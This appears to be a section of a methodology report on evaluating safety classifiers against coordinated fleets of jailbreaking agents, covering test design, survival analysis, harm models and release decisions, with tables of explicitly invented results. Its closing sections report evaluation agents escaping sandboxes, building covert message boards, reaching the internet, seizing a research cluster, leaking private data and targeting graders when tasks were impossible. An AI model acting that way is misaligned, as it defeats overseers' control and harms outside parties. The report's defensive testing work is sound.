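Graders that return a verdict can still be wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues checked the labels from two widely used benchmarks by hand and found that the labels did not reliably identify answers that could help someone do harm. They therefore report how many attack prompts each detector caught and make no claim about how much harm it prevented.

Better data can correct some of these errors. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat's real conversations, and the classifier then refused 0.038% of live traffic. The threshold was stricter than it needed to be for that target, but it did not produce several times the expected number of false alarms. A fixed collection of attacks cannot provide a similar check on robustness, because attackers choose each request after seeing what happened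 to the last one.

### Numbers, sharing and enforcement

To measure what coordination adds, a test would have to compare groups of attackers of different sizes, with and without shared results, while the provider enforces its rules. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular in which detection ended a run and later runs could read a log of earlier failures. However, the target was a simple tripwire on a file, not a safety classifier.

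Brown and colleagues' test of their cross-account monitor came closer in another respect, because the monitor was running while people attacked it. The experiment had six attackers, and it did not compare them with a larger group, such as 60, or measure how much they gained from one another's results.

None of the tests in the table varied all three conditions. The human tests had 183 and 339 participants, but their totals don't show how the results would change with ten times as many people. The two automated searches used information from earlier queries in later ones, which gives some evidence of what feedback adds, but neither compared agents with a shared record to agents without one.

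| Test | Attackers | Varied their number? | Varied sharing? | Live enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, invited test | 183 active people | No | No | No bans reported |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 339 people | No | No | None; classifiers left unchanged |
| Cunningham and colleagues, four systems | Bounty hunters | No | No | No bans reported |
| UK AI Security Institute | One automated search per classifier | No | No | Accounts exempt from bans |
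| Li and colleagues | One automated search per judge | No | No | None |
| Brown and colleagues, cross-account monitor | Six people with 1,159 user IDs | No | No | Monitor active and revised during the test |

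## How to run the test and decide from its results

A test of coordinated attackers has to vary the number of agents and whether they share results, while the provider's bans and monitoring operate as they would for real customers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that today's evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and do not cover access controls or monitoring after release.

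The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a sequence of steps that also suits a coordinated search. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular retests and then decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

### Writing a claim that can fail

The test needs a more specific claim than "the classifier is robust". For example, a developer could claim that the funded group described earlier, with 50 agents, $50,000 and 30 days, has less than a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The tester also has to define success, such as one method that gets useful answers to at least six of eight test questions.

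The claim also needs a limit on false positives, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass any robustness test. In this example, the limit is 0.1% of harmless requests.

The 10% limit determines how many runs the tester needs, where a run is one complete search by the whole group. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 29 clean runs in a row are enough to support the claim with 95% confidence. A 5% limit would require 59 clean runs.

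The tester should also decide before the test which runs to exclude. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested whether agents that operate a web browser obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Against two recent models, the attacks succeeded in 2 of 158 attempts. Both successes came from a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment, so Saban excluded the task and reported 0 in 140. The reason is plausible and Saban gives both counts, but a tester who chooses exclusions after seeing the results can find a reason to drop a breach they don't want to report.

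### Harmless questions and independent graders

Testers should not let hundreds of agents collect real weapons advice, because every successful attack would leave dangerous text in the logs. They can use a harmless subject instead and train the test copy of the classifier to block it. Before the test, they should check that the classifier flags plain requests about the substitute as often as it flags plain requests about the real subject. If it flags the substitute more reliably, the test will overstate how well the classifier resists attack.

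Clymer and colleagues note that answers to harmless questions may be available on the internet, so an attacker could submit an answer that didn't come from the assistant. They describe three ways to grade answers. In the most realistic, attackers don't know the right answer and lose time for each wrong submission, as a real novice would. In a more lenient version, which they use for their main example, wrong submissions have no penalty, but each person can submit only once every five minutes. The most cautious option is to show attackers the right answer in advance, so they know immediately when the assistant is wrong.

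A limit of one submission every five minutes works for people, but fifty agents could submit 14,400 answers a day and use the grader for feedback that no real attacker has. The limit should apply to the whole group. Alternatively, the tester can grade everything after the run and use the logs to find when the first universal jailbreak occurred.

The graders should not work for the developer or know which run an answer came from. SecureBio, which evaluates models' biological capabilities, withholds solutions and scoring information from developers in its private evaluations. It forbids developers to train on any part of the test, and it reports only overall statistics so that they cannot tune a model to particular questions.

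### Rebuilding the deployed system

The test copy needs the same classifiers, thresholds, request caps, ban rules, cross-account monitor and repair schedule as the product, and the same staff should respond to alarms. If a developer sells the model through several access tiers or platforms, each needs its own result. GovAI recommends this because safeguards can differ between them.

Small differences in setup can greatly change a test's results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same automated attack on the same small open model with slightly different but reasonable settings. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the model's standing instructions. Testers should record every setting and use the live product's settings wherever possible.

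A cross-account monitor also needs ordinary traffic to compare the attackers with. The tester can replay harmless traffic and add the attackers' accounts in a realistic proportion. In the final evaluation of the monitors described earlier, Khilar scored each sample of traffic with and without the campaign, and counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign and none without it. This prevents a false alarm from counting as a success.

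In some runs, the attack should grow gradually while the monitors are still learning what is normal. When Khilar's simulated campaign did this over the weeks of the learning period, detection fell sharply for every monitor, and almost to zero for two of them. A tester who always starts the attack after this period would miss the problem.

Clymer and colleagues propose running the repair process every 24 hours or after an attacker has obtained a few answers, whichever comes first. They assume a novice can use only about three answers a day, so a tester who collected all the answers before the daily repair would make the safeguards look worse than they are. But a group of agents could collect all the answers before the repair, so a tester simulating such a group should keep the product's actual repair schedule.

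### The eight-cell comparison

The test varies three things: whether there is one agent or fifty, whether there is a shared record, and whether enforcement is on. This gives eight combinations, or cells. Every cell gets 800,000 requests and the same spending limit, number of starting accounts and attacker model. The total computing for the agents' reasoning should also be the same in every cell. Otherwise, fifty agents might do better than one just because they had more accounts or more computing.

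A single agent has nobody to share results with, so the shared record needs a definition that also works for one agent. Suppose agents work in sessions of 2,000 requests and forget everything when a session ends. If the record is on, they write down what they tried and whether the classifier flagged it, and any agent can read these notes in later sessions. If it is off, agents start every session without notes. One agent would work through 400 sessions in sequence, while fifty agents would work through eight each.

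An equal budget means that every group may send the same number of requests. If enforcement stops some groups from sending them all, the tester should not allow them extra requests to compensate, because the comparison measures this loss too.

The results below are invented. In the cells with enforcement, a new account costs $1, the attackers can open 1,000 a day, and each account lasts for about 20 requests before a ban, so they can send about 20,000 requests a day, or 600,000 in 30 days.

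| Agents | Shared record | Enforcement | Runs that found a universal jailbreak (of 10) | Length of a run that found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Off | 2 | 800,000 requests in 28 days |
| 1 | Yes | Off | 6 | 800,000 requests in 28 days |
| 50 | No | Off | 2 | 800,000 requests in 1 day |
| 50 | Yes | Off | 5 | 800,000 requests in 2 days |
| 1 | No | On | 1 | 600,000 requests in 30 days |
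| 1 | Yes | On | 3 | 600,000 requests in 30 days |
| 50 | No | On | 0 | 600,000 requests in 30 days |
| 50 | Yes | On | 3 | 600,000 requests in 30 days |

With a shared record, 17 of 40 runs found a universal jailbreak, compared with 5 of 40 runs without the record. If the record made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance less than one time in 100. No single pair of cells gives nearly as strong evidence. For example, with fifty agents and no enforcement, the counts are 5 of 10 with the record and 2 of 10 without it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. Testing all eight cells lets the tester use every run for each of the three comparisons, but combining cells makes sense only if the record helps in roughly the same way in all of them.

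Fifty agents achieved about as many breaches as one agent because both setups had the same query budget. Without enforcement, the fifty agents finished within two days, while the single agent took 28. Enforcement removed this advantage because the supply of new accounts then limited the speed of both setups.

Attacks succeeded in 15 of 40 runs without enforcement and 7 of 40 with it. A gap of this size would appear by chance about one time in 12, so the tester would want more runs before relying on the result.

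Eighty full runs could take 64 million requests, which would cost about $1.3 million at two cents each. A developer testing its own system would pay less, and some runs would end early. A tester who cannot afford all eight cells should keep the one with fifty agents, a shared record and enforcement, because only that cell matches the attacker in the claim. The other cells help the developer understand the result and decide what to improve.

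### Measuring time to the first breach

For every run, the tester records how many requests, accounts and days the attackers had used when they found the first universal jailbreak, and how many flags the provider had collected when its monitor first raised an alarm. If the alarm came a week before the jailbreak, the provider had a week to stop the search, but an alarm after the jailbreak could only help limit the damage.

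If a run ends without a breach, we know only that the attackers would have needed more requests than they sent. Statisticians call such a result censored. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to automated attacks on AI agents in *Helpful to a Fault*. They allowed up to ten strategies for each harmful task and recorded which one succeeded first, if any did.

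The usual estimate of the share of searches without a breach after *q* requests is the Kaplan–Meier curve:

$$S(q)=\prod_{q_i\le q}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of runs that found their first universal jailbreak after *qᵢ* requests, and *n* is the number of runs still searching just before that. The next table shows the calculation for the ten invented runs with fifty agents, a shared record and no enforcement.

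| Requests sent | What happened | Runs still searching just before | Estimated share without a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | Breach | 10 | 90% |
| 210,000 | Breach | 9 | 80% |
| 340,000 | Breach | 8 | 70% |
| 400,000 | A server failed and one run ended | 7 | 70% |
| 520,000 | Breach | 6 | 58% |
| 690,000 | Breach | 5 | 47% |
| 800,000 | Four runs used up their budget | 4 | 47% |

The run that the server failure ended counts as a search without a breach up to 400,000 requests and then drops out. Averaging only the five successful runs would give 376,000 requests and wrongly suggest that attackers always succeed well within their budget. The final estimate of 47% is very uncertain because there were only ten runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 75%.

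Talokar and colleagues also reduce the curve to a single number by adding up, over the whole budget, the share of attacks that have already succeeded. With a budget counted in requests, this gives the average number of requests attackers have left after they find a working method. In the invented runs, it is about 218,000 of the 800,000 requests. For fifty agents without a record, it is 39,000 if the two breaches came after 450,000 and 760,000 requests. If two classifiers fail equally often by the end of the budget, this number shows which one failed sooner.

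Another measure is the hazard, the chance that the next attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. Talokar and colleagues use a Cox model, a standard method for comparing hazards, to estimate how much the attacker's language changes the hazard for the same harmful task. A tester could also use it to estimate the effect of a shared record. But the standard model assumes that the effect stays constant, and a shared record should become more useful as it fills up, so the tester should plot the curves with and without the record before summarising the difference in one ratio.

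Bans make the analysis harder because the Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that runs that stop early would have gone on like the others. This is reasonable after a server failure but doubtful after a ban, because clumsy attackers are likely to lose their accounts first. For a claim about what a group can do with $50,000, a group that runs out of money or accounts has failed, so the tester counts it as having no breach for the whole 30 days. The survival curve is then more useful for the cells without enforcement, where it shows how the classifier performs alone.

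The tester has to measure false positives and the monitor's false alarms at exactly the settings used in the runs, including any repairs made along the way. The false-alarm rate is easy to underestimate. Khilar drew 960 samples of harmless traffic from 24 weeks, and one monitor gave no false alarm on any of them. If the samples were independent, this would put the false-alarm rate below about 0.3%. But samples from the same week resemble one another, so Khilar counts only 24 independent observations, which raises the bound to about 12%. Requests within a run are not independent either when agents share results.

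### From test results to an estimate of harm

A developer cannot estimate how much harm to expect from the number of requests before a breach alone. Clymer and colleagues propose a method that links the two in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method uses human attackers, each of whom produces an evasion-cost curve, which plots the number of harmful requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. The developer adds the hours lost to bans, which a separate team estimates as described earlier, and extends the curves to longer searches.

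Testers can estimate human attackers' hours from logs. Sharma and colleagues divided their 2025 trial into short intervals, counted each interval in which a participant sent at least one request, and chose the interval length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey. For agents that run day and night, money and calendar days are better measures of effort than hours.

The developer then puts the curves into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. The expected harm per year is

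$$R=n\,h\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *n* is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, *h* is the average harm from a successful attack, *p(t)* is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f(t)* describes how long people persist. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift.

Safeguards reduce harm in this model by making the work take longer. If a novice makes *q* requests a day and needs *E(r)* extra days to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

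$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{q}\right)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires 100 answers and a novice can use two a day. Without safeguards, the work takes 50 days, and 10% of completed attempts succeed. Twenty people a year try, and 40% of them persist for 50 days, so the model gives an expected 0.8 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards add 100 days and only 5% of people persist for 150, the figure falls to 0.1.

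Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer keeps testing after release and corrects any dangerous rise in risk within one month. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level, because novices need a long time to turn answers into a weapon. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and say a month would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

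The model is much less suitable for a coordinated group because it treats attempts as independent, while a shared universal jailbreak removes the 100 extra days for everyone. In the example, the expected number of successful attacks returns to 0.8 a year, even if most testers needed hundreds of hours per answer. Averaging the testers' curves would not show this, because the public's risk depends on the first group to find and share a method.

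Adding the hours lost to bans suits the lone novice with less than $30,000 for whom Clymer and colleagues designed the model, but it creates a similar error for a group with accounts in reserve.

The model also assumes that answers beyond a fixed number per day don't help an attacker. But a novice with automated agents could collect all 100 answers on the day a jailbreak appears and read them over the next 50 days. A repair on day 30 would come too late to block any of those answers. It would still help somewhat, because novices cannot foresee every question they will need to ask.

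Clymer and colleagues considered the sharing of jailbreaks. Their testers may buy jailbreaks on black markets, their developer pays for reports of new ones, and the simulation starts with a jailbreak that everyone can use. They state that some of the model's assumptions are false and that its inputs are highly uncertain. A tester can keep the model's structure and replace the individual curves with one survival curve for a whole group. That curve gives the chance that somebody finds a universal jailbreak in a given month, and the simulation then estimates the harm done before the developer repairs the classifier.

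### Making the decision

In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute argues that setting thresholds for safeguard measurements would make release and access decisions more transparent. In the continuing example, the developer set two thresholds before the test: less than a 10% chance of a universal jailbreak, and at most 0.1% of harmless requests blocked.

The developer offers the model through three kinds of account. Ordinary accounts need only a phone number. Verified accounts require an identity document and have a separately trained classifier. Some business accounts leave no stored data. The tester uses fifty agents with a shared record and enforcement for all three kinds, which all meet the limit on false positives. The results are again invented.

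| Type of account | Price of a new account | Why runs without a breach ended | Runs with a universal jailbreak | Chance of a breach consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | $50 | Money ran out after about 20,000 requests | 0 of 30 | Below 10% |
| Ordinary | $1 | 30 days passed, after about 600,000 requests | 9 of 30 | 15% to 49% |
| Business, no stored data | Unknown | The tester stopped after 50,000 requests | 0 of 10 | Below 26%, for 50,000 requests only |

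The result for verified accounts supports release to verified customers, provided the nine methods found through ordinary accounts also fail against the separate classifier. The tester has to try those methods because attackers could practise on ordinary accounts first. If any of them worked, the 30 clean runs with verified accounts would be weak evidence. The attackers sent only 20,000 requests per run, but that used up their $50,000, so the test covers everything the group in the claim could afford. It doesn't cover attackers who steal verified accounts, or a fleet with $5 million.

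The claim is false for ordinary accounts, because even the lowest chance consistent with the result is above 10%. The developer should let only verified customers use the model for the dangerous subject and send ordinary users' questions about it to a weaker model.

The developer can use the logs to find what to fix before the next test. Suppose the monitor raised an alarm on the second day of every run with ordinary accounts, after about 15,000 flags, and staff needed two weeks to find and close the attackers' accounts. If six of the nine breaches came more than a week after the alarm, a response within a week might have prevented those six. The remaining three breaches in 30 runs would still not support the claim, so the developer would also have to improve the classifier and repeat the test.

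The business accounts had no breaches, but the result is inconclusive because the tester ended the runs before the attackers had used up their money or time. In a typical batch of ten searches on ordinary accounts, nine would also show no breaches if stopped that early. The right decision is to rerun the test with a full budget and, until then, to treat business accounts like ordinary ones. The developer also needs to find out what attackers would pay for a business account.

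The decision should have an expiry date. A new model, a changed threshold or a published jailbreak can make the result obsolete. The AI Security Institute recommends planning the next assessment before release.

### Common errors

Weak attackers produce the most misleading clean results. None of Saban's 140 attempts with handwritten instructions succeeded, but the true success rate could still have been as high as 2.6%. Saban then tried an automated attacker, which also failed in all 100 attempts but had only five tries at each combination of task and attack. This result is a floor on what attackers can achieve, since Saban acknowledges that attackers with more queries might do better. The paper also calls it a ceiling in one place, which is wrong. The same two models did badly as coding agents, and one method succeeded every time against one of them. A clean result in one subject or product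 is therefore poor evidence about another.

Testers can check their attackers by running them against a system with a known weakness. Saban's setup recorded success rates of 6–7% against older models in simpler tasks, so it could at least detect a success. For a safety classifier, testers could use an older version that people have already broken. If the agents cannot break it with their full budget, their failure against the new version is little evidence that the new version is robust. Testers should also count how often the attacker model refuses, because a refusal looks the same as a failed search in the final count.

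Human attackers need good reasons to try hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them well for success and excluding people who own shares in the developer, since shareholders would gain if the classifier passed the test.

Testers can use accounts exempt from bans to measure the classifier alone, but not to estimate what an attack would cost outside the test. Reports should state which test conditions used these accounts.

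Developers can also unintentionally tune a classifier to the test. To limit this, some questions should stay hidden until the final test, and the developer should train on the attacks only through its normal repair process. Small question sets also make the measured success rate imprecise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 questions, its true success rate could be anywhere from 42% to 58%. They also criticise comparisons between attacks with unequal budgets, because these make the attack with the larger budget look like the better method.

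Finally, testers may extend a curve too far beyond their data. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that a fitted survival curve matched the measurements only up to a budget that depended on the number of prompts in the test. Beyond that budget, the single hardest prompt determined the result and the curve changed shape. An extrapolation can justify a larger test or a restriction, but not a claim that the classifier would hold against ten times the tested budget.

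### Keeping the test contained

This kind of test gives many capable agents a strong reason to get around restrictions. Such agents escaped during the hacking evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were running with reduced safeguards. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

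One cause is relevant to testing classifiers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. According to METR, some were impossible. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for other ways to pass. An effective classifier also gives attacking agents a task they may be unable to complete, so a better classifier may make them more likely to target the grader, the logs or the network. The tester should let agents stop and report failure without losing any reward, and should end runs at a fixed budget.

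The isolation between agents also failed. They turned an internal service for installing software into a message board, and several of them used it to reach the internet. This would also spoil an eight-cell comparison. If the agents without a shared record were secretly sharing information, the cells with and without one would look alike, and the tester would wrongly conclude that sharing adds nothing. The tester can check for this by putting a different harmless phrase in each agent's notes and searching the other agents' requests for it.

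Each agent should therefore have its own sandbox, share no writable service with the other agents, and connect only through a gateway that reaches nothing but the test copy of the assistant. The tester can install any extra software the agents need beforehand. The gateway should keep the official count of requests and flags where the agents can't access it. OpenAI has since announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and more computing power for monitoring the agents' reasoning.

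Someone also has to stop the test when containment fails. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the board, and resumed its evaluations. The agents had a new board by 8 July. The leaders responsible for the repair had not known about the first board. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

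A rule written before the test would have left less to judgement. For example, the rule could automatically stop every run after any connection outside the permitted list, or any contact between agents that should be isolated. Only someone outside the evaluation team should be able to restart the test, and only after the team has explained the cause in writing.

The budget should include money for reading the logs. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they say the agents were often unreliable.

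### What to disclose

A successful test produces working jailbreaks, which need as much protection as the test itself. During the July incident, some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, so the tester should store successful methods where the agents cannot reach them. The tester should also give the methods to the developer at once and warn other developers whose assistants may have the same weakness. The public report can omit the methods.

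The test report should contain enough for readers to judge its claim: the attacker's agents, accounts, money and time, the number of runs, the survival curve, the false-positive rate, and which enforcement was active. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of models' dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry and research. No comparable standard covers coordinated attacks on classifiers, but GovAI's recommendations include reporting how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.

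Developers will want to remove some details from the report for security or commercial reasons. METR let OpenAI redact non-public information from its report, and stated on the first page that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Before they begin, outside testers can ask for the right to publish such a statement.
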